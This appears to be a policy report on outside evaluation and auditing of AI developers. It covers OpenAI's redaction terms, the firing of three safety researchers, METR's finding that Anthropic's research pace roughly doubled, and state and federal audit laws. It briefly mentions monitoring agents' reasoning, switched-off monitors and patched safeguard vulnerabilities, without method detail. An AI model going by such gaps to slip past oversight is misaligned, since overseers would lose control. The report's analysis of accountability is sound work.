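OpenAI's terms give Apollo partial control over what it publishes. thezvi quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that a monitor had been switched off for a week, and Apollo had no logs to prove it, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could still say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain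 how that limited its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to confirm true but embarrassing statements.

Transluce has a different restriction. It cannot publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public otherwise learns least about.

### METR's own terms

METR now has its own policy for these engagements, *Our approach to working with AI companies* (October 2026). METR wants developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators be open about redactions and the limits of their access.

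An employee is more likely to mention a skipped test if no manager is in the room. A developer that can delay a report until after a release may not need to censor it. METR's policy also allows redactions, which makes it more realistic than a demand to publish everything. OpenAI's monitoring pilot would not have met METR's standard for openness about redactions. OpenAI's later rule that Apollo can speak freely only to employees on an approved list would be hard to reconcile with private interviews.

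METR cannot force developers to accept its terms, but it has some bargaining power because few organisations have its reputation, and its approval gives a developer more credibility than an unknown company's would. Its position is weaker if a competing evaluator will accept worse terms. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that without standards, developers' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report. If all serious evaluators insisted on the same minimum terms, developers could not so easily get a better deal by going to another evaluator.

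### Whether the evidence should be public

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but gives her own view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026). She thinks it is too early to talk mainly about "verifying" and "auditing", because developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to cleanly prove or disprove. She wants evaluators to investigate the important questions as scientists would and to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could assess its judgement for themselves.

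She expects three benefits from this. Developers could learn enough about one another's safety practices to copy and test them, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from going fast, could help set standards. The public could see which evaluators did good work, so a developer would gain less by hiring a friendly one.

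The last benefit matters most for conflicts of interest. METR or a university could look for mistakes if Accenture published its tests, data and reasoning, and it would then matter less that Anthropic had paid for the work. Given only a conclusion, readers would have little besides Accenture's incentives to judge it by.

Developers reply that some of this information could help malicious people, and that some of it, such as details about training and computing power, is commercially valuable. Both concerns are valid. Cotra wants companies to describe their methods in enough detail for competitors to reproduce them, which is close to what the companies fear. One person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that information a developer considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, so the two are hard to separate. Cotra accepts that perfect transparency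 is impossible, and notes that she and her colleagues did not publish their prompts or code from the Hugging Face investigation.

The case for secrecy is weaker for information that shows whether a developer followed its framework. The date of a safety test or the job title of the person who approved a release wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or train a better model. Descriptions of vulnerabilities are more sensitive, but mainly until someone fixes them. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found in its production safeguards, so it could probably let them publish much more of the 61-page report now.

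### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information, in work that included dealings with an outside evaluator, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three were safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

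Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had really fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

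Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Wang warned that people still at the company would conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outsiders.

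OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. OpenAI denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It said it would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes, and it agreed with the letter that monitoring models is important. It did not describe the breach, because it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

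Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company may fairly fire someone for leaking its secrets and may have good legal reasons not to discuss the details. The researchers have an interest in defending themselves. But OpenAI has not described any specific act that would justify firing them, and most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

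The firings could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, even if OpenAI's account is true. If the main contact with METR can lose his job over how he communicated with METR, his former colleagues need to know what is allowed. OpenAI could tell them in writing what they may share with an evaluator and whom to ask when they are unsure. California's new whistleblower protections probably would not help, because they do not clearly cover employees who report to evaluators.

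Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of the four organisations in its agreements of 16 November, but gave it a narrower assignment than METR had wanted. All three former employees criticised those agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access, and said OpenAI could easily hide whatever it wanted under them. Balesni recalled that outside evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements to their access in the week he left. He said he had asked colleagues why OpenAI was negotiating at all when Altman had already made a public promise, and that nobody had a good answer. None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI.

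## A disputed threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research leaves less time to check that one model is safe before it helps build the next. In August 2026, the company said publicly that it had not reached this threshold, but in November it said that it had. METR spent most of the time between these statements studying the company's internal data, and published two reports on its findings on 5 November.

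### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's policy uses the phrase "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes from the company's filing to investors. In its August risk report, Anthropic quantified this as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", SiliconANGLE reported. Anthropic therefore crosses the threshold when AI helps it make two years' worth of progress in one year.

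A twofold speedup has to be measured against a baseline. One possible baseline is the company's own pace before AI helped much. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) instead describes the claim in the August report as a comparison with how fast the same research would go today without AI. These baselines can give different answers. If Anthropic doubled its pace by hiring hundreds of researchers, it would be moving twice as fast as before, but AI would have contributed nothing. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be moving in 2026 without Claude, so somebody has to estimate it.

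When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans extra security, logging and alignment tests, but it must delay development only if it has a clear lead or if every competitor with such a model is well protected. The firmest obligation that follows is to get an outside review if it significantly redacts a risk report on such a model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and that description mostly fits this part of the current version.

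Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter. The company said then it would add security protections before rolling out a model that could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers, or that sped up development too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

### What Anthropic said in August

Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August. The report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and disclosed a gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons that it had missed for eleven months.

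Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low". Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for Anthropic's products and systems, and this had made research significantly faster, but the company did not believe it was twice as fast. Anthropic added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Its most useful tests had stopped helping because the models were already scoring close to the maximum.

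METR also read a private version of the report. After comparing the two versions and other internal data, it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. For example, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic said publicly that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

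The public statement was therefore literally true, but few readers would have guessed how close the estimate was to the threshold of 2. With any realistic margin of error, an estimate of 1.97 can't show that the true figure is below 2. Someone who saw the private numbers would have considered the question open, while the public learned only that Anthropic had become less sure. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply to a claim like this, though Anthropic could answer that it made the claim in good faith and disclosed its doubts.

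### METR's eleven weeks of research

METR worked on its main study from 12 August to 29 October. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon slow it down. thezvi reproduces METR's list of what it received, which included:

- benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, with sample tasks and answers;
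- past data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, and on the computing power it used;
- staff numbers, and which employees were responsible for which advances;
- surveys of how much staff thought AI helped them, by team;
- the amount of code that staff merged, and the cost of running AI agents;
- internal documents on research that AI had done by itself.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of subjects agreed beforehand but left out the most sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably made the study much better, but METR therefore depended on Anthropic's employees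 for a good deal of its evidence.

METR had not expected to find a large acceleration. It thought each advance would be harder than the last and progress would depend on ever more computing power, so a big speed-up would require a big increase in something else. By the end, most METR staff on the project believed that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they still disagreed about parts of the evidence. The result deserves somewhat more weight because METR's staff had to change their minds to reach it.

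### How METR calculated the speed-up

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, which makes it possible to compare models released years apart. METR compared how fast this number rose from one Anthropic model to the next before and after October 2025.

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, it would have started rising by 19. Since 2 lies well inside the interval, we can't tell from this calculation alone whether Anthropic's pace had doubled.

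The estimate depends partly on models the public has never used. METR was told about three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Without the newest models, the acceleration is less clear. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single large jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same.

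Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), thezvi and Rodriguez report several estimates, which differ mainly because they rest on different models and assumptions.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's own estimate in September |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | Anthropic's figures before METR added newer unreleased models |
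| METR's calculation | 1.9 | The index, with those models included |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | All its evidence, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher | About 1.4 | The index, treating Mythos as a one-off jump |

METR's overall range is wider than its statistical interval because the index itself could be misleading. Ord makes the strongest objection to the calculation, which is that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain makes the rest of the line less steep. METR tried different statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version still showed the pace roughly doubling.

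Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part readers could see. He may be right, but readers would then have to give up a specific objection because of evidence they can't examine. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, took a more useful approach by trying to test the result with public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

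### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as it stood in October 2026, but stressed that this number is very uncertain. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as a cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration in late 2025, and METR thinks causes other than AI did play a large part then, but they don't explain why it lasted. The timing also points to AI, because the index began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

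The 80% figure matters because of the words "attributable to AI" in the threshold. If Anthropic's old pace was 1 and its present pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI's share of it is about 0.7. On that reading, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is below 2. Another reading compares the present pace with what it would be without AI, about 1.2. The present pace is about 1.6 times that, also below 2.

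But METR's baseline runs until October 2025, and Anthropic's researchers were already using AI by then. The pace before AI helped at all may have been slower, which would make the total speed-up larger. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow for other reasons, in which case the speed-up from AI would be smaller. An honest assessor could therefore defend an estimate above or below 2.

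Some sceptics doubted the whole finding. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, mentions replies from David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, also speaking for themselves. Sceptics complained that the public report lacked rigour, partly because of the redactions, or argued that Anthropic's progress came from spending on computing power, which was growing even faster. METR's data address part of the second objection, because rapid but steady growth in training compute could explain rapid progress but not why progress sped up. However, agents that do research also need computing power, so some of what METR credits to AI may depend on Anthropic's ability to pay for it.

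### Why benchmarks and research can move at different speeds

An index of benchmarks measures how good the finished models are, but it doesn't directly measure how useful they are or how much research Anthropic did to produce them. Benchmarks favour tasks with answers that a program can check, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. Anthropic's models also improved more slowly relative to competitors' models than relative to Anthropic's own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models to the tests less than competitors had.

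The index can also understate progress. METR points out that AI's scores in mathematics have not begun rising much faster, even though models have started to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

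Suppose half of a research project is coding and the other half is waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the experiments, the whole project takes a little over half as long as before, making it only about 1.8 times as fast. An honest report of a twelvefold gain in coding speed would therefore be consistent with METR's estimate.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) had made a more careful attempt in July. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and calculated what this implied about each researcher's total output. All of his models suggested that coding agents alone had more than doubled that output. He published this as his own opinion, and noted that others at METR disagreed and that only Claude had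 checked his math. His result concerns individual researchers, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's overall progress had doubled by July. It was still an early reason to doubt that the company was comfortably below its threshold.

### Low risk from a model past the threshold

METR's other report of 5 November reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

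Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning. A model may greatly speed up research without being able to cause a disaster itself. The danger comes from its successors, which arrive sooner than the people responsible for safeguards had planned. A company that waits until the risk is high may have too little time to improve its security and monitoring. A reassuring answer about the July models therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have begun the work it had planned for this point.

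In May, METR complained that Anthropic's previous report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration short of full automation. By November, METR believed such an acceleration was happening.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. This was her personal judgement, and it went further than METR's report, which said only that this was plausible. The difference may be in how much doubt each would accept before concluding that the threshold had been crossed. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026, said after the study that he had been seriously wrong.

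### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public, a much broader right than it had over METR's embedded team. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and many of METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

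METR tried to make up for the redactions with a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers can see the 1.9 estimate and the index behind it, but not most of the reasoning for the 80% share due to AI. They also can't check METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which produced perhaps the most alarming finding in the study. METR saw no sign that shortages of computing power, data or new ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It said it was not confident in this view, which had changed several times as it received more detail.

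Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, responded the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions and that he shared many of them. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the costs and benefits.

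METR's account of the drawbacks of hiding evidence appears in a German translation, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. The public can't weigh that evidence for itself or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, so it has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal for a question this important. METR concedes that the report is not transparent about the evidence.

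McCandlish's argument is a good reason to hide a new training method, but a less convincing one for keeping readers from assessing the 80% figure, because whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. Anthropic could perhaps have published AI's share of the acceleration in each broad area of research, with a range, without revealing which techniques worked. thezvi repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Officials could then read the evidence without handing it to competitors, though they would need expert help to interpret it.

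### From "imminently" to "crossed"

A few days before METR published its reports, Anthropic amended its filing to investors to warn that, with future models, it "may imminently meet" the definition in its policy. Anthropic said that it had not found that any current model had passed the threshold and was still evaluating the data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. It also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again. Anthropic declared the threshold crossed five days after METR's reports.

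Rodriguez describes the declaration, which Anthropic made in another version of the filing. The company based it on the current pace of progress and on what it expected from its next models, and said it was evaluating the implications. The declaration did not settle the disagreement about July. If METR is right that the July models were already past the threshold, Anthropic made the declaration about four months late. During those months, it finished training at least two more powerful models.

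McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy and what new safety steps it was taking. Anthropic does not appear to have published the analysis by early December, though Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November did describe new steps. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after dozens had already moved. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

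These are substantial changes. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay could weaken Anthropic's position. Several of the changes match what Anthropic had planned to do at this threshold, such as protecting model weights better. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic was acting in advance to meet a higher standard. The policy probably did not require the delay. Its commitment to wait applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, which the company would struggle to claim with competitors close behind.

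The policy does not seem to have changed yet. In its early November filing, Anthropic said it was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. It did not expect that it could safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

### Who may declare a threshold crossed

Under its policy, only Anthropic can declare that a model has crossed the threshold. METR could publish its view that this was plausible, and Cotra could say that it had probably happened, but neither statement obliged Anthropic to act. Because Anthropic decided in August that no model had crossed the threshold, it also had no duty to have anyone else check that decision.

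METR checked it anyway, at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting METR, which could not have found the 1.97 figure otherwise. A developer that wanted to avoid the question could have kept its numbers private.

It is hard to tell how much METR influenced the declaration. Anthropic had its own data and was already warning investors before METR published its report. But Anthropic had read the report in order to redact it, so it knew the findings before publication. Those findings probably made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying that the threshold had not yet been reached, especially while it was selling shares.

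Anthropic's next risk report will show whether the declaration has any practical effect. Anthropic promises a report every three to six months, so the next is due by about mid-February 2027. If it covers a model past the threshold and Anthropic redacts it as heavily as it did METR's study, an outside review should be compulsory. But someone at Anthropic or on its Long-Term Benefit Trust would first have to declare the report significantly redacted.

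Anthropic could also decide in advance whether an uncertain estimate counts as crossing the threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would count if the company had to prove its pace was below 2, but not if it had to act only on proof that its pace was above 2. The policy could name the index and the baseline years, and could impose the same duties when a reviewer finds a crossing plausible as when Anthropic declares one. Under that rule, the duties would have begun on 5 November at the latest, whatever Anthropic thought of METR's reasoning.

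## Laws and agreements that call for outside audits

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Capitol News Illinois (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in the country. By contrast, METR could study how fast Anthropic's research was moving only because Anthropic invited it.

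Developers have less control over compulsory audits than over voluntary ones. A company can't skip a year in which it expects bad findings, or drop out quietly, as any of the four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report could have done. If no audit report appears, outsiders know that one is missing. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the audit's value depends heavily on what the auditor has to examine and what happens after a bad report.

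### What Illinois requires

Illinois's SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers the same large developers as California's SB 53 and copies most of its duties, including the ten topics a framework must address. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to follow a framework and have an audit begin a year later, because lawmakers postponed them from 2027. A company that becomes a large developer after those duties begin has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. Lawmakers also amended the rules on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* says amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*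 (2026).

The auditor has to check compliance with all of section 10 of the Act, including whether the developer wrote a framework, followed it, published the required report with each new model and sent the state its summaries of risk from internal use. Section 10 also bans false statements about compliance, so the auditor should compare what the developer told the public with what it did. The required audit doesn't cover the duty to report serious incidents, which is in section 15, and that omission is odd after the attack on Hugging Face.

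In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have enough authority to carry it out. The lead auditor signs the report, which also lists the people who worked on the audit, their methods, the kind of information they saw and any conflicts of interest.

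An audit like this might have helped in the dispute over what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the auditor would have had to take a position after seeing OpenAI's internal evidence. But the report might have come out months after the release, and the word "substantially" would have let the auditor treat a real breach as an exception to a generally good record.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention interviews or tests on live systems, so a developer could argue that "materials" means only documents. An auditor who sees only documents can confirm that the company approved a monitoring system but not that the system works. Like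 California's, the new whistleblower protection does not cover employees who volunteer information to an outside auditor.

### Choosing the auditor and publishing the report

Under SB 315, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but not on terms that depend on the result. These rules would stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but they may not stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic while helping clients adopt Claude, because the Act does not define "financial interest". A court could read the phrase to mean only ownership, or to include any large commercial relationship. The Act also does not prevent a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more agreeable one the following year.

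Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact the same kinds of material as under SB 53.

Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer keep its redactions. This is a serious weakness because officials may have to decide whether to sue using the same incomplete document the public sees. However, the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps with a subpoena.

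Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to have an audit and failing to follow one's own framework are both violations. A company hiding a serious breach would therefore risk no larger a fine by skipping the audit than by letting an auditor find the breach. Skipping the audit would also attract attention, which is probably the better deterrent, since companies of this size can easily afford the fine.

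### Following a framework and having a good one

SB 315 calls for the auditor to check whether a developer follows its framework, but not whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

A developer that promised outside tests only "as appropriate" could arrange none and still pass the audit. To judge whether its framework was adequate, the auditor would have to decide whether the developer should release the model without outside tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess both compliance and adequacy, by checking a company's claims and comparing its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

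Compliance audits are still useful, because a competent auditor could find tests that a developer skipped or ran badly. But they also give developers more reason to write vague frameworks, since an expert will check each specific promise every year. A review of whether the framework itself is adequate would counteract this, because the reviewer could reject a framework that is too vague to protect anyone.

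### California's two laws on auditors

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes. The table is based on the enacted texts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A public registry of AI auditors | A state designation for expert "independent verification organizations" |
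| When it starts | Auditors must register from January 2029 | The agency must publish its criteria by January 2028 |
| Who qualifies | Anyone who supplies the required information and pays a fee | Companies, nonprofits and universities with proven expertise in assessing AI risks |
| Whether others may do the same work | No, if the audit concerns controls needed to comply with state law | Yes |
| How an organisation loses its status | The agency removes it for a violation, after a chance to fix the problem | The agency suspends or ends the designation, for example over a conflict of interest |
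| Legal benefit to the developer | None | A court can take into account that an audit took place |

An auditor registering under AB 1405 must describe its services and procedures and list any certifications it holds, but does not have to pass an examination. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law requires auditors to assign people with the right skills, but the agency will learn of violations mainly through complaints.

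AB 1405's independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. The bill forbids an audit if the auditor has any business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, so Accenture would have more trouble qualifying to audit Anthropic. Auditors also may not review systems they designed or operated, or assign anyone who, as an employee of the audited company, was materially involved in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months.

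An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version forbids it only during the audit. An auditor could therefore give a company a favourable report and start negotiating for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the audited company, and the law does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The report must describe ways to fix each deficiency, where appropriate, and any important gaps in what the auditor was allowed to see. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these rules by following their own professional standards.

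AB 1405 probably does not apply to most of METR's current work, because testing a model's abilities is not the same as auditing a company's controls. It could well apply to a compliance review like the one Anthropic plans, if the review covers a framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow.

SB 813 was originally much more ambitious. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the first version would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model if a private body approved by the Attorney General had certified the model. That would have given companies equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. People harmed by a certified model would have lost their claim even if the certifier had made a mistake.

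Under the final law, a developer's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A jury could treat the audit as evidence that the developer was careful, and the plaintiff could argue that the audit was poor. This rule is much fairer to victims, but it gives developers little reason to pay for an expensive audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

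The legislature also dropped a provision that might have helped with adequacy. A later version, which appears in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, counted both a check that an AI system complied with state law and an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as covered audits. The final definition refers only to the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The designated organisations will still need expertise in assessing risk, but developers don't have to ask for their opinion.

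Some of the criteria might be a problem for METR. The agency must consider whether an applicant is operationally independent of the companies it assesses, and METR relies on those companies for free use of their models. Cybersecurity lapses can count against an organisation that is already designated, and METR had two near misses this year. The agency could still reasonably designate METR, because METR has disclosed all of this and has some of the most relevant experience.

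### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have a different outsider answer each of the two questions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with several colleagues from both parties. They based it on a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

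According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, each large developer would hire an auditor to certify that it follows its own framework. For the very largest developers, a separate, federally licensed verification organisation would judge whether the framework, if followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, so a developer could pass its audit and still fail this review.

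This is a better design than the one in Illinois, but it depends on strict verifiers. They would compete for business, and developers would presumably prefer a lenient one. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the model, says this would make verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could approve bad frameworks for years before any outcome exposed it. Officials would need to check the quality of the verifiers' reasoning before a disaster happens.

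Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A summary in PolicyRisk's *HR9925* describes an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would help in the most extreme cases, but most adverse findings are about weaknesses that could matter in a year or two.

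The bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post that otherwise favours quick action on the bill, points out that no clause ties the override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, the override could survive, leaving developers with neither state nor federal rules to follow. The post suggests that one more sentence would fix this. SB 315 already has a gentler arrangement that lets developers follow a federal law instead of the state's if the federal audit requirements are at least equivalent.

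OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, CBS News reported in September in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill was then still in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The White House accord

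On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that he also described it as a way for the industry to "self-police".

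Each signatory therefore decides in practice who counts as an external auditor and what that auditor may see. Illinois, by contrast, defines what the audit must involve and fines companies that fail to get one. The accord could still have some indirect legal effect, because a company that falsely claimed to have appointed an independent auditor might break consumer-protection law.

Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Five days after the signing, he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which may take on that work.

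Since the accord was signed, Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its systems, and OpenAI has made agreements with four evaluators. The accord probably had little to do with either step, because both companies had promised this kind of access earlier in September. The evaluators' assessments also differ from an audit of a company's controls.

### What happens after a bad report

An evaluator who finds something alarming has to report it to someone who can act on it. Charnock and colleagues compare having no formal reporting procedure with reporting to a senior employee responsible for safety, to an independent body such as the board, or to a government agency.

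A senior employee can usually act fastest and needs the least explanation, but may have approved the decision that the evaluator is criticising. At Anthropic, for example, criticism of a risk assessment might go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who helped approve it.

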